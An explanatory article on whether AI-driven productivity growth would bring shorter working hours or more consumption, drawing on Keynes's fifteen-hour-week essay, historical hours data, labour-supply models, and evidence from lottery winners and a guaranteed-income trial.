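# Would AI productivity gains give people more leisure or more consumption?

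## Keynes's fifteen-hour week and what happened to hours and consumption

When people produce more per hour of work, they can consume more, work less, or both. Over the past century and a half, people in rich countries did both, but took most of the gain as goods and services. Artificial intelligence (AI) may now raise output per hour again, perhaps by a great deal, which has revived the old question of how people will use the gain. The best-known answer dates from 1930, when the British economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that people might work fifteen hours a week within a hundred years, a figure no country is near today.

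### Keynes's essay and its four premises

Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) as the Great Depression set in, in reply to people who thought economic progress had ended. He reckoned that for about four thousand years before 1700, the standard of life in the world's civilised centres had never been more than twice as high in one period as in another, because people made few important inventions and accumulated little capital. Invention and capital accumulation then sped up, and the average standard of life in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold. Keynes projected the trend forward. Capital that grows by 2% a year multiplies about seven and a half times in a century. Technical efficiency in Europe was improving by more than 1% a year, and American factories had raised output per head by 40% between 1919 and 1925. He predicted that in a hundred years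 the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930.

Whether richer people would also work less depended on what they wanted. Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them lifts them above others. The desire for superiority may be insatiable, since it grows with the general standard. But Keynes thought people might satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, in the sense that they would prefer to give their remaining energy to something other than getting richer. He thought the struggle for subsistence could be over, or nearly so, within a century if there were no major wars or major population growth.

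Keynes suggested the fifteen-hour week as a way to keep people occupied when they hardly needed to work at all. He worried that people trained to strive would not know what to do with their freedom, and he expected "the old Adam" in them to need some work for contentment. They would therefore spread the remaining work as widely as possible, and a fifteen-hour week "may put off the problem for a great while". He offered this figure far more loosely than his forecast about living standards. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, points out that the wording was speculative, although later writers have generally read it as a prediction. Keynes also expected job losses along the way, as employers learned to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He called this "technological unemployment" and considered it temporary.

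The forecast has four premises: productivity, meaning output per hour worked, rises a great deal; workers receive the gain; they prefer extra time to extra goods; and they can choose shorter hours. Keynes supported the first with figures and the third with his distinction between two kinds of need. He said very little about who would receive the gain, beyond supposing that "all of us, on the average" would be better off, and nothing about how an employee who wanted a shorter week would get one.

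### Paid hours, housework and leisure

Much of the disagreement about whether the forecast failed comes from people using different measures. Hours per worker is the average for people with jobs. Hours per person is the average for the whole population, or for everyone of working age, so it also changes when people stay in school longer, retire earlier or lose their jobs. Leisure is the time left after paid work, housework, care and personal necessities such as sleep.

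The Depression shows why time without paid work should not be counted as leisure. In the long US series assembled in *Productivity and Keynes's 15‑Hour Work Week Prediction for 2030* (Beretta, Bariviera and colleagues, 2024), the average worker's annual hours fell from 2,316 in 1929 to 1,756 in 1938, slightly below the 2019 level. Over the same period, the number of unemployed Americans rose from 1.6 million to 10.4 million. Both changes count as a fall in hours worked, but few of the people affected had chosen to work less.

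Ignoring housework causes the opposite mistake, because it leaves out work that people do. Most labour surveys record little besides paid hours, so a woman who gives up ten hours of washing and cooking for ten hours in an office appears to have lost ten hours of free time. Aguiar and Hurst (2006), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, suggest defining leisure as the activities for which money is a poor substitute for one's own time. A household can spend less time cooking by buying a microwave or a takeaway meal, but it cannot buy anything that reduces the time it takes to watch a match. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world's domestic labour takes roughly as many hours as the labour that counts towards national income. Nobody ran a time-use survey before the 1960s, however, so for earlier periods historians can trace paid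 hours but can only guess at leisure.

### Working hours since 1870

In the industrial countries, average annual hours per worker fell from more than 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 by 2000, according to the historical series by Huberman and Minns that Dasdan cites. Our World in Data's *Working Hours* quotes the economist Dora Costa's summary of the change in the United States, where people worked ten hours a day, six days a week in the 1880s, eight hours a day, six days a week by 1920, and eight hours a day, five days a week by 1940. Worldwide, Andreescu and colleagues estimate that annual hours per worker fell from about 3,200 in 1800 to about 2,100 in 2025. The 1800 figure means sixty hours or more every week of the year. Europe's present average of about 1,600 corresponds to 35 hours a week with five weeks of paid holiday.

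In these series, the figures before 1960 come mostly from surveys of manufacturing. Factory hours in Europe had also been rising for decades before the 1830s, so a comparison that starts in the early nineteenth century starts near a peak. But hours fell in every long series, whether measured per worker or per head of population. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2016) found that hours per head in 25 countries fell by an average of 0.46% a year from 1870 to 1998, or about 45% in total. For every country except Britain, the first data points are extrapolations. They conclude that Keynes was "wildly off quantitatively" but had the direction right.

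Productivity growth has shortened working hours, despite the common claim that it never did. Dasdan comes close to making that claim by writing that the capacity for leisure "remains unrealized", though the same paper cites the fall from 3,000 hours a year to 1,800. The decline has been slow and uneven. In South Korea hours rose steeply between 1950 and 1980 before they fell, and in China they rose in the 1990s and early 2000s. British hours per person stopped falling around 1980. The latest figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, range from about 1,350 hours per worker a year to more than 2,200, compared with 780 for a fifteen-hour week.

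The impression that hours do not fall comes mostly from the postwar United States. Hours per worker fell there too, but hours per person held steady because a much larger share of the population took jobs. Boppart and Krusell find no significant trend in hours per American aged 15 to 64 between 1950 and 2013. Economists built this constancy into their standard growth models, but among the other countries Boppart and Krusell examine, only Canada looks similar.

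Consumption, meanwhile, rose as much as Keynes expected. According to figures collected by Beretta and colleagues, real output per American was 6.4 times as high in 2019 as in 1929, already well within the range he had predicted for 2030. This happened despite a world war and a 2.7-fold increase in population, while Keynes had assumed no major wars or population growth. Households' share of output fell from 74% to 67.5%, but consumption per person was still nearly six times as high.

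### How much of the gain people took as time

Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year and hours per worker fall by 0.4% a year, close to the historical pace. After a century, productivity is 7.2 times its starting level (1.02¹⁰⁰), and hours are 0.67 times theirs (0.996¹⁰⁰), a fall of one third. Output per worker is the product of the two, about 4.9 times its starting level. Consumption rises by the same factor if people save a constant share of their income and the share of people with jobs stays the same. In this example, people take 0.4 points of each year's 2% growth, or about a fifth, as shorter hours and the rest as goods.

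If people in the example had kept their original living standard and taken the whole gain as free time, a forty-hour week would have shrunk to five and a half hours. They took a fifth of the gain as free time, and at that pace a forty-hour week would take about 245 years to fall to fifteen hours.

Andreescu and colleagues write that the world used 35 to 40% of its long-run productivity growth to reduce hours, which seems to contradict this because they count differently. World productivity rose about 24-fold between 1800 and 2025 and output per head about 15-fold, so output today is some 38% below what unchanged hours would have yielded. The same method gives a third in the worked example. They also estimate that hours fall by 0.15% for every 1% rise in productivity, so the share taken as time is 15% when measured by growth rates. In Boppart and Krusell's formula, when productivity multiplies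 by γ, hours multiply by γ^(−ν) and consumption by γ^(1−ν), where ν is the share of growth that people take as time. This share is about 0.2 in the example and 0.15 in the world data. Boppart and Krusell explain it by people wanting more free time as their incomes rise, which slightly outweighs the incentive to work more when hourly wages are higher.

The American record is below both. Beretta and colleagues' table implies that between 1929 and 2019 productivity rose 6.9-fold while hours per worker fell by 24%, so American workers took about a seventh of the growth as shorter hours. Annual hours per head of the whole population fell by only 7%, because more people had jobs, and by that measure the share was about 4%. Most of the reduction in hours per worker came before 1980. Between 1980 and 2019, output per hour rose by about 80% while annual hours per worker fell by only 2%, so AI may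 not shorten the American working week as electricity and the assembly line did.

### School, pensions and women's paid work

Averages for workers leave out people who do not work, and the changes in that group have been just as large. In *How Much Does the World Work?*, Gethin and Saez (2026) combined labour surveys from 160 countries, covering 97% of the world's population. They reject Keynes's forecast more firmly than anyone else in this literature, calling the idea that people work less as the world grows richer "entirely wrong".

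Gethin and Saez base their case on people aged 20 to 59, with or without a job. In the United States, this group averaged about 30 hours of paid work a week in 1900 and still does today. Men now work fewer hours, but far more women have jobs, and in many countries the two changes have cancelled out. But teenagers and people over sixty work much less in rich countries than in poor ones. Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and public pensions, because once they account for school attendance and pension coverage, a country's income no longer predicts how much the young and the old work.

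Boppart and Krusell had also looked at schooling and age, and found that they explained little. Time spent on schooling rose by less than two hours a week per American between 1900 and 2005, too little to account for the drop in work. Population ageing also had a very small effect. But their age test holds each age group's hours at the 2005 level, so it captures the growing number of old people but not the effect of people retiring at ages when they used to work, such as 68. If the hours of Americans in the middle of life stayed flat, much of the American decline must have come from that change. The two studies are harder to reconcile for western Europe. Boppart and Krusell find falling hours among people aged 15 to 64 since 1950, whereas Gethin and Saez report stable hours in the prime of life. Students and early retirees explain some of the gap, but neither study shows whether they explain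 all of it.

The figure for 1900 may also be too low, because old censuses recorded the unpaid farm work of wives and daughters badly. Andreescu and colleagues describe a U-shaped curve in women's employment, which was high in the farming societies of the early nineteenth century, fell with the rise of the factory and the male breadwinner, and rose again from the middle of the twentieth century. If the 1900 figure misses much of the unpaid farm work, hours in the prime of life have fallen since then.

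Retirement is a real gain in free time, although weekly working hours do not measure it. Beretta and colleagues quote the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who argues that people enjoy their leisure in retirement and that saving for it is one reason they work more than fifteen hours a week beforehand. Longer schooling keeps a seventeen-year-old out of the labour force but adds little leisure.

Comparisons between countries today show a weaker version of the historical pattern. *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Gethin and Saez's research, reports that the average adult works 23 hours a week in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. Those averages include adults without jobs and count unpaid farm work but not housework. Hours are highest in the middle in large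 part because people in middle-income countries work around 50 hours a week in factories and shops, compared with about 40 on farms. Bick and Fuchs-Schündeln had earlier found a steadier decline, with adults in poor countries working substantially more than those in rich ones, among both men and women and at every age. The two studies differ on the shape of the curve and on people in mid-life, but both find fewer hours per adult in rich countries than in poor ones. That gap is small compared with the gap in productivity. An hour of work produces about €4 in sub-Saharan Africa and €55 to €60 in the United States, Germany or France. *Global Working Hours*, Gethin and Saez's full paper, describes the link between hours and development as weak overall, and these figures support that description.

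### Leisure in American time diaries

Leisure can change while paid hours stay flat, as it did in the United States. Aguiar and Hurst linked five surveys, from 1965 to 2003, in which Americans wrote down or reported what they had done over a whole day. These diaries are more accurate than asking people how long they usually work, because the entries have to add up to 24 hours. The sample covers non-retired adults aged 21 to 65, and the figures below adjust for changes in age, education and family.

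| Change in hours per week, 1965 to 2003 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work, without commuting or breaks | −6.4 | +4.6 |
| Housework, shopping and other household work | +3.7 | −11.1 |
| All work, with commuting and breaks | −7.9 | −7.7 |
| Leisure | +7.9 | +6.0 |

In 1965 the average man spent 61 hours a week on paid and household work combined, and the average woman 54, so these reductions are large. Women gained free time even though they took on more paid work, because their household work fell by more than twice as many hours as their paid work rose. Aguiar and Hurst compare the rise in leisure to an extra five to ten weeks of holiday a year and value it at 8 to 9% of all American consumption in 2003. This estimate probably understates the lifetime change, because the sample leaves out retired people, who live longer than they used to.

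The table excludes child care because the 2003 survey recorded it more thoroughly than the earlier ones, so the apparent jump in parents' time may be an artefact. Aguiar and Hurst checked the jump against diaries kept by children and found an increase of at most half an hour a week.

More importantly, *The Increase in Leisure Inequality*, a follow-up paper by the same economists, found that almost all of Americans' gain in leisure came before 1985. That fits with hours per worker levelling off around 1980, and suggests that the easy savings in housework had run out too. After 1985, less educated men gained leisure while more educated men lost some. Less educated men also became less likely to have a job, which explains some, but less than half, of the divergence. Some of the time their diaries record as leisure is therefore time they might have preferred to spend in paid work.

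*Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* documents a clear fall in paid work among men aged 21 to 30 since the early 2000s and a sharp increase in the time they spend on games and computers. By contrast, Americans aged 35 to 44 have lost more than 16 minutes of leisure a day since 2003, mainly to work, sleep and child care, according to Financial Advisor's *Elder Millennials Have Less Time for Fun*.

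The most recent figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), show that Americans aged 15 and over averaged 3.0 hours of work and 5.2 hours of leisure and sport a day in 2025, weekends included. Half of the leisure was television. Men had 5.6 hours of leisure and women 4.8, and women still did about 50% more housework than men. Leisure varied more by age, from 3.9 hours among people aged 35 to 44 to 7.4 among those over 75. A government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks that autumn, which may have distorted the averages slightly. The survey's totals are not comparable with Aguiar and Hurst's because it includes teenagers and pensioners. The work average comes to 21 hours of paid work a week, which is closer to Keynes's fifteen than the standard working week would suggest, because Americans' free time is concentrated in youth and old age.

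### Was productivity high enough for fifteen hours?

Most explanations for why the fifteen-hour week never arrived concern what people want or what employers allow. Beretta and colleagues offer a simpler one, that Americans still do not produce enough per hour. If they are right, Keynes's forecast failed on the premise he thought safest, and a large rise in productivity from AI might make it come true.

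They start from the fact that hours per worker equal output per worker divided by output per hour. They fix hours at 780 a year, which is fifteen a week without holidays, and set output per worker at some multiple of its 1929 level of $23,209 in constant dollars. They then calculate the output per hour this would require and compare it with the $78.9 they expect for 2030.

| Output per worker, compared with 1929 | Output per hour needed for 780 hours a year | Expected 2030 productivity as a share of that |
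|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $59.5 | 133% |
| 3 times | $89.3 | 88% |
| 4 times | $119.0 | 66% |
| 6 times | $178.5 | 44% |
| 8 times | $238.0 | 33% |

The exercise has some merit as a reading of Keynes, who promised both a short week and a much higher standard of living. Few people have noticed how much productivity growth that combination requires. Cutting American annual hours from 2,316 to 780 while raising output per worker fourfold would require a twelvefold rise in output per hour. Raising output per worker eightfold would require an almost 24-fold rise. Output per hour actually rose about sevenfold up to 2019.

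Beretta and colleagues go further and conclude that Americans work long hours because they have to, not because they want to, but that does not follow from the table. Productivity is too low for a fifteen-hour week only if output per worker must also be at least three times its 1929 level. If twice that level is enough, productivity was already high enough in 2019, when an hour of work produced $68.7. At that rate, a year of fifteen-hour weeks, or 780 hours, would have produced about $53,600 per worker, roughly what an American worker produced in the early 1960s. Matching the 1929 output per worker would have taken six and a half hours a week. Whether the living standard of the early 1960s is enough depends on what people want, and the calculation already assumes an answer to that.

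The choice of country matters too. Keynes wrote about Britain, where the standard of living in 1929 was half that of the United States, as Beretta and colleagues note. The lower end of his forecast, four times the British level, was therefore about twice the American level. American productivity has been high enough for some years to provide that standard of living on fifteen hours of work a week.

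To rule out growing wants as an explanation for long working hours, Beretta and colleagues cite a long-running household survey in which estimated real consumption per adult fell from $5,858 in 1981 to $2,646 in 2011. It is not credible that American consumption halved over those thirty years. They also cite the national accounts, which show real consumption per person rising from $8,989 in 1947 to $39,955 in 2019. They call this increase deceptive because consumption has stayed close to two thirds of output. But output grew so much that the same share of it bought far more, and Americans could have given up much of that extra consumption for more free time.

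## Why higher pay both discourages and encourages work

Over the long run, workers have taken about a fifth of productivity growth as free time and the rest as goods. Economists usually explain this split by two opposing effects of a pay rise. Suppose a woman works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, earning $800, and her employer doubles her pay. She could work 20 hours and still earn $800, work 40 hours and earn $1,600, or choose something in between. Because she is richer, she can afford more free time and tends to work less, which is called the income effect. But an hour off now costs her $40 in lost pay instead of $20, which gives her a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how quickly goods lose their value to her as she gets more of them.

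### A household that chooses between time and goods

The economist Thomas MaCurdy used a simple model of this choice in 1981. A household that consumes c and works h hours gets satisfaction, or utility, of

c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − ψh^(1+1/θ)/(1+1/θ)

The first term is the benefit of goods and the second is the burden of work. The parameter σ (sigma) sets how fast the value of extra spending falls as consumption rises. An extra dollar of spending adds c^(−σ) to utility, so a household that doubles its consumption values the next dollar half as much if σ is 1, and a quarter as much if σ is 2. An extra hour of work lowers utility by ψh^(1/θ), which rises with the hours already worked. The parameter ψ (psi) measures how much the household dislikes work in general, and θ (theta) measures how flexible people are about their hours. Economists call θ the Frisch elasticity. It is the percentage by which hours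 change when the wage changes by 1% and the value of an extra dollar stays the same, as it roughly would if the pay rise lasted only a few weeks.

The household keeps adding hours until the last one is only just worth working. That hour brings in the wage w, and each dollar of it is worth c^(−σ), so at the best choice of hours

w·c^(−σ) = ψh^(1/θ)

If the household lives on its wages and spends them all, then c = wh. Putting this into the equation gives w^(1−σ) = ψh^(σ+1/θ), which means that hours are proportional to the wage raised to the power

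(1−σ)/(σ+1/θ)

This number is the elasticity of hours, the percentage change in hours when the wage rises by 1%. The 1 in the numerator comes from the substitution effect and the σ from the income effect. When σ = 1, the two effects cancel. If the wage doubles, an hour of work buys twice as many goods, but each is worth half as much to the household, so the hour is worth the same as before and hours don't change. When σ is above 1, the value of extra goods falls by more than half and the household works less, while a σ below 1 leads it to work more.

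With σ = 1.75 and θ = 0.5, the elasticity is −0.75/3.75, or −0.2, which is close to the historical record. Doubling the wage then reduces hours by 13%, because 2^(−0.2) is 0.87. The woman in the example would cut her week from 40 hours to just under 35 and spend about $1,390 instead of $800.

To cut her week from 40 hours to 15, she would need a far larger raise. With an elasticity of −0.2, her wage would have to rise by a factor of (40/15)⁵, or about 135. She would then consume about fifty times as much as at the start. The required raise is very sensitive to the elasticity. At −0.15, which is nearer the world average, her wage would have to rise almost 700-fold, and at −0.3 only 26-fold.

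The calculation also assumes that tastes stay the same for centuries, that pay rises in step with productivity, that wages are people's only income, and that they can work any number of hours they like. It applies the elasticity far outside the observed range. It therefore illustrates how weakly working hours responded to higher pay in the past, but is a poor way to predict when the fifteen-hour week will come about.

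The same formula shows how far Keynes's expectations were from actual behaviour. He expected a fifteen-hour week and a living standard four to eight times as high. Starting from 40 hours, and with θ still at 0.5, people would choose that combination if σ were between about 2.4 and 3.1. His prediction required extra goods to lose their value somewhat faster than they did, but it did not require people to stop wanting goods.

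### Boppart and Krusell's theory of falling hours

MaCurdy's formula is one of many that produce falling hours, and Boppart and Krusell worked out what they all have in common. They started from a class of preferences that King, Plosser and Rebelo described in 1988 and that macroeconomists have used ever since. In that class, utility depends on c·v(h), where v can be any function that declines as hours rise. The income and substitution effects of a steadily rising wage then always cancel, so the economy can grow at a constant rate forever while people work the same hours.

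Boppart and Krusell replace v(h) with v(h·c^(ν/(1−ν))), where ν (nu) is again the share of growth that people take as time. When ν is above zero, each hour of work is more burdensome to a richer household. If ν is 0.2, a household that has doubled its consumption finds one hour of work as burdensome as it used to find 1.19 hours. As the household grows richer, it cuts its hours just enough to keep the total burden constant. When ν is zero, the function reduces to the older class, and when ν is negative, hours rise with productivity. MaCurdy's model belongs to the new class, with ν equal to (σ−1)/(σ+1/θ), which is the elasticity above with its sign reversed.

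Boppart and Krusell's main theorem is that if tastes do not change over time, productivity grows at a constant rate, and people respond with constant growth in consumption and a constant percentage fall in hours, whatever wage they started from, then their preferences must belong to this class. Economists can therefore explain a century and a half of falling hours without assuming that people became lazier or that governments forced them to work less. But the theorem does not show that preferences caused the fall. Boppart and Krusell obtained their value for ν from the historical trends in productivity and hours, so the theory is bound to fit those trends. A law or a trade union that shortened the week by 0.4% a year would have produced the same trend in hours. Boppart and Krusell reply that over such long periods institutions must themselves respond to what people want. This is plausible,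 but trend data cannot test it.

Other data give the theory some independent support. Among the 21 countries Boppart and Krusell examined, hours fell more between 1955 and 2010 where productivity grew faster, with South Korea as the exception. A 1966 study of 18 countries found an elasticity of hours with respect to income per head of about −0.11. Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante estimated a MaCurdy-type model on American household data, and their results imply a ν of 0.18.

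Comparisons between individuals fit the theory less well. Many economists believe that well-paid people work longer hours than badly paid people, and the theory, taken at face value, implies the opposite. Boppart and Krusell answer that people with high wages may differ in other ways. Someone who minds effort less will probably study harder, earn more and work longer, so high pay would go with long hours without causing them. They concede that they have not settled the matter. Their theory also covers only the hours of people who have jobs, so it leaves out schooling and retirement.

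The postwar United States is the main exception, and Boppart and Krusell list possible reasons without measuring them: the Reagan-era tax cuts, baby boomers reaching working age, women entering paid work, and slow growth in the median wage. Slow wage growth fits the theory best. If most workers' pay hardly rises, both effects are small, and their hours should change little.

A rival theory also explains the past decline in working hours but implies that the decline will end. It assumes what economists call Stone-Geary preferences, under which people must first secure a minimum level of consumption. The poor work long hours to reach it, and hours fall as rising wages make the minimum easier to afford. Once people are rich enough that the minimum hardly matters, hours level off and further productivity growth doesn't change them. Keynes, by contrast, thought that people would largely stop working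 after they had met their basic needs. Boppart and Krusell doubt that the Stone-Geary process is slow enough to produce a steady decline over more than a century, but they leave the question open.

*Labor supply when productivity keeps growing* (Boppart, Krusell and Olsson, 2023) models what happens if hours keep falling for as long as productivity grows, as the economists' own theory predicts. Households in the model face different risks and cannot fully insure against them. Hours fall towards zero, but the relative distribution of work and consumption between households barely changes. People might not share the decline evenly, however. *Labor Supply in the Future* (Krusell, Olsson and Boppart, 2017) points out that holding a job takes a minimum amount of time. If jobs cannot be divided into shorter hours and people want to work less, the share of people with jobs will shrink, rather than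 everyone working a shorter week.

### Higher wages compared with unearned income

A pay rise sets off both effects at once, so data on wages and hours show only the difference between them. Kimball and Shapiro (2010), in *Labor Supply*, asked whether the two effects are both large or both small. This is hard to answer because two large effects that nearly cancel look the same in the data as two small ones.

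Unearned income separates them. A dividend, a transfer or a lottery prize makes a household richer without changing what an hour off costs, so it brings only the income effect. In the model, the household now consumes c = wh + n, where n is unearned income. A little more n raises consumption, which lowers the value of the next dollar, and the household cuts its hours until the last one is worth working again. If it had been living on wages alone, it gives up

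σθ/(1+σθ)

of earnings for each extra dollar. With σ = 1.75 and θ = 0.5 that is 0.875/1.875, or about 47 cents. The household spends the other 53 cents on goods. For the woman on $20 an hour, an extra $10 a week would mean 14 minutes less work.

The elasticity of −0.2 combines two effects. When the wage rises by 1%, the income effect lowers hours by 0.47% and the substitution effect raises them by 0.27%. An equal gain in unearned income would have only the income effect, so it would lower hours by 0.47%. People would therefore cut their hours more than twice as much per dollar gained if they received the proceeds of AI as dividends or transfers rather than as higher pay.

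Other values of σ and θ would match the history of hours equally well but imply quite different responses to a windfall. The elasticity is again −0.2 with σ = 1.5 and θ = 1, or with σ = 4 and θ = 1/11, but the household gives up 60 cents of earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income in the first case and 27 cents in the second. When wages rise, the substitution effect can only raise hours, so the income effect has to be at least as large as the fall in hours it explains. If higher wages alone brought about an elasticity of −0.2, people must therefore give up at least 20 cents of earnings for each dollar of unearned income, whether or not MaCurdy's formula holds.

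Kimball and Shapiro concluded from survey evidence on how people respond to a large windfall that both effects are substantial, with a Frisch elasticity of about one. In the simple model with σ = 1, that elasticity would mean people earn 50 cents less for each dollar they receive. Economists have since gained access to records of what people did after receiving real money.

### American and Swedish lottery winners

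People with high unearned income differ from other people in many ways, so comparing their hours proves little about how the income affects work. Someone may own shares because she worked hard, or she may be ill and therefore both work less and receive a benefit. A lottery comes close to an experiment because chance decides which players win.

Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, linked American state lottery prizes to tax records for 1999 to 2016. The sample was 90,731 people aged 21 to 64 who won at least $30,000. Half the prizes were below $68,000 before tax, so most winners could not have lived on the money for long. The researchers compared each year's winners with people who would win later. The two groups' earnings followed the same trend before the win and diverged immediately afterwards. Winners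 earned about $3,600 less in the first full year, a drop of 10%, and the gap widened slightly in the following years.

For every $100 of prize money after tax, households earned about $2.30 less in each of the next five years. To compare this with the model, Golosov and colleagues estimated in two ways how much of the prize people used each year. They first assumed that winners spread the money evenly over the rest of their lives, up to age 80, which gave about $7,500 of extra unearned income a year. Then, without that assumption, they inferred each household's wealth from the interest and dividends on its tax return, which gave about $8,300. These estimates suggest that winners saved most of the prize and drew on it gradually.

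By the first method, for each extra dollar of yearly unearned income, households earned 52 cents less, paid 11 cents less tax on their earnings, and consumed 58 cents more. The extra dollar and the tax saving together covered the lost earnings and the extra consumption. Golosov and colleagues calculated consumption from income rather than observing it directly, so the earnings figure is more reliable than the consumption figure.

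Households gave up an average of 52 cents of earnings per dollar, but the amount ranged from 31 cents in the quarter that was poorest before the win to 67 cents in the richest quarter, which therefore took more of the money as time than as goods. About half of the fall in winners' own wages came from people who stopped working, and the rest from people who kept working but earned less. Among winners aged 62 to 64, an extra $100,000 raised the chance of leaving work for at least a year by about five percentage points.

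Swedish lottery winners reacted much less. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied lotteries in which they could show that prizes were randomly assigned among players. Winners reduced their earnings at once and kept them lower, by similar amounts whatever their age, sex or education. In an early draft based on records of about 2.5 million players, they reported that the reduction lasted more than ten years and came both from shorter hours and from people leaving work. But the reduction was modest. Using a life-cycle model, they estimated that a 20-year-old gives up 17 cents of lifetime earnings per dollar of unearned income and a 60-year-old 4 cents. A 2015 version put the average at 11 cents.

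### A thousand dollars a month for three years

Lottery players choose to play, and a large cheque may not affect people as a regular income does. A trial by the research organisation OpenResearch avoided both problems. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, updated September 2025) analyses the results. Two charities in Texas and Illinois enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with household incomes of up to three times the official poverty line. A random draw gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020, with no conditions attached. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group. Household income before the trial averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

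Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. The share of recipients in work was 3.9 percentage points lower. Incomes rose in both groups over the period, but excluding the payments, a recipient's own income was about $1,800 a year lower than it would have been. Recipients received $950 a month more than the comparison group, or $11,400 a year, so they gave up about 16 cents of their own income for each extra dollar. Their households as a whole gave up about 29 cents.

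The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), a blog post, reproduces the original abstract, which put the losses at $1,500 a year and 2.0 percentage points. In the updated version, employment falls by 2.2 points according to participants' survey answers, 6.6 points according to employers' records, and 3.9 points when Vivalt and colleagues combine the two. The household figure of 29 cents depends on a correction. Participants' answers implied a loss of $4,200 a year, which Vivalt and colleagues reduced to $3,300 because the same kind of question seemed to exaggerate individual losses.

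The trial also recorded what people did with the time, which tax data cannot show. Participants filled in a diary on a phone app for one random weekday and one random weekend day each month. Leisure increased more than any other use of time. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in child care, exercise and job search. Recipients also did not find better jobs, although supporters of cash transfers often argue that extra money lets people wait for a good one. Recipients felt better than the comparison group in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

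### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Who received the money | Earnings given up per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| MaCurdy's model with σ = 1.75 and θ = 0.5 | A household living on wages alone | 47 cents |
| Golosov and colleagues | American lottery winners | 52 cents (31 in the poorest quarter, 67 in the richest) |
| Cesarini and colleagues | Swedish lottery winners | 17 cents at age 20, 4 cents at age 60 |
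| Vivalt and colleagues | Low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 | 16 cents (29 for the whole household) |

The average American lottery winner behaved much as the model predicts. Most of the apparent conflict with the OpenResearch trial disappears when one compares similar people. The trial's participants had low incomes, so they are best compared with the poorest winners. The lottery figures count both spouses' earnings, so the trial figure to use is the one for the whole household. The trial's households gave up 29 cents per dollar, and the poorest quarter of lottery winners gave up 31.

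Poorer households may respond less because they have fewer earnings to give up. Only about 58% of the trial's participants had a job when it began, and the rest could not work less. The model's figure of 47 cents is for a household that lives entirely on wages. If half of a household's spending money comes from benefits or relatives, the same values of σ and θ give only 30 cents. Rich and poor households could therefore have the same tastes even though their income effects differ.

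Larger prizes reduce earnings by less per dollar won, because people who have already stopped working cannot work any less. Among American lottery winners, annual earnings fell by more than $5.50 per $100 won for prizes under $300,000, but by less than $1 for prizes over $1 million. An influential American study from 2001 found small effects in a sample whose median prize was $750,000. Golosov and colleagues show that this and other earlier American studies also understated the fall in earnings and overstated the gain in wealth. When they applied the earlier studies' measures to their own data, they got similarly small effects.

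The studies may also disagree because people spread the money over time differently. In the lottery study, winners appeared to save most of a prize for later years. The trial's recipients spent nearly everything as it came, on goods or on time off, and may have ended up slightly deeper in debt than the comparison group. Over three years, they received about $34,000 more than the comparison group. If a 30-year-old spread that sum over the next fifty years, it would add about $1,200 a year to her income, and the model would predict her earnings to fall by about $550 a year. The observed fall was $1,800. Calculating the response per dollar requires knowing how much of the money people use each year, which lottery studies have to infer.

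None of this explains why the Swedish estimates are so much lower. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the Swedish figures compare all the earnings a person gives up over a lifetime with the whole prize, including the part that pays for retirement. Suppose an American wins at 44, retires at 65, and earns $2.30 less each year for every $100 won. Discounted at 2.5% a year, the lost earnings add up to nearly 40 cents per dollar won. That is lower than 52 cents but still far above the Swedish estimates. Golosov and colleagues also find clearly smaller responses in Europe when they use comparable measures, and they warn against applying one country's estimate to another. Neither study establishes why the responses differ.

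The Swedish result is hard to reconcile with the view that rising wages alone shortened the working week. If a young Swede gives up at most 17 cents per dollar, the income effect of a 1% rise in lifetime wages can lower hours by at most 0.17%, and the substitution effect must offset some of that. A long-run elasticity of −0.15 would require a substitution effect close to zero, and one of −0.2 would be impossible. Either Swedish lottery players are unusual, or something besides higher pay, such as pensions or legal limits on hours, helped shorten the working week. The American estimates, however, are large enough to account for the whole historical decline.

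### From one household to a whole society

A lottery prize leaves wages, prices and other people's incomes unchanged, but a payment to everyone would affect them. If millions of people cut their hours by 5%, employers would be short of staff and might raise wages, which would lead some people to work more again. If the government funded the payment by taxing some households, those households would be poorer and have a reason to work more, which would offset at least part of the income effect on the recipients. Taken literally, the American lottery estimates suggest that moving a dollar from the richest quarter to the poorest would raise total earnings, because the payer would earn 67 cents more and the recipient 31 cents less. But those estimates come from people who gained money, and losing money may not have the opposite effect. An income tax would also lower take-home pay for each hour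 worked, so people would lose less money by taking time off.

For these reasons, the lottery results don't directly show the effect of a universal basic income. In a 2021 version of their study, Golosov and colleagues put bounds on that effect using a life-cycle model with a realistic tax system. The cash trials are no easier to extrapolate from. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a review of American trials by the think tank AEI, identifies small samples, high dropout rates and disruption from the pandemic as problems, and cautions that even the best trials may not predict the effects of a permanent national scheme. The OpenResearch trial had a large sample and kept in touch with about 96% of its participants, but they knew the money would stop after three years. Anyone who gave up a job would have to find another when the payments ended, so leaving was riskier than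 it would be with a permanent income.

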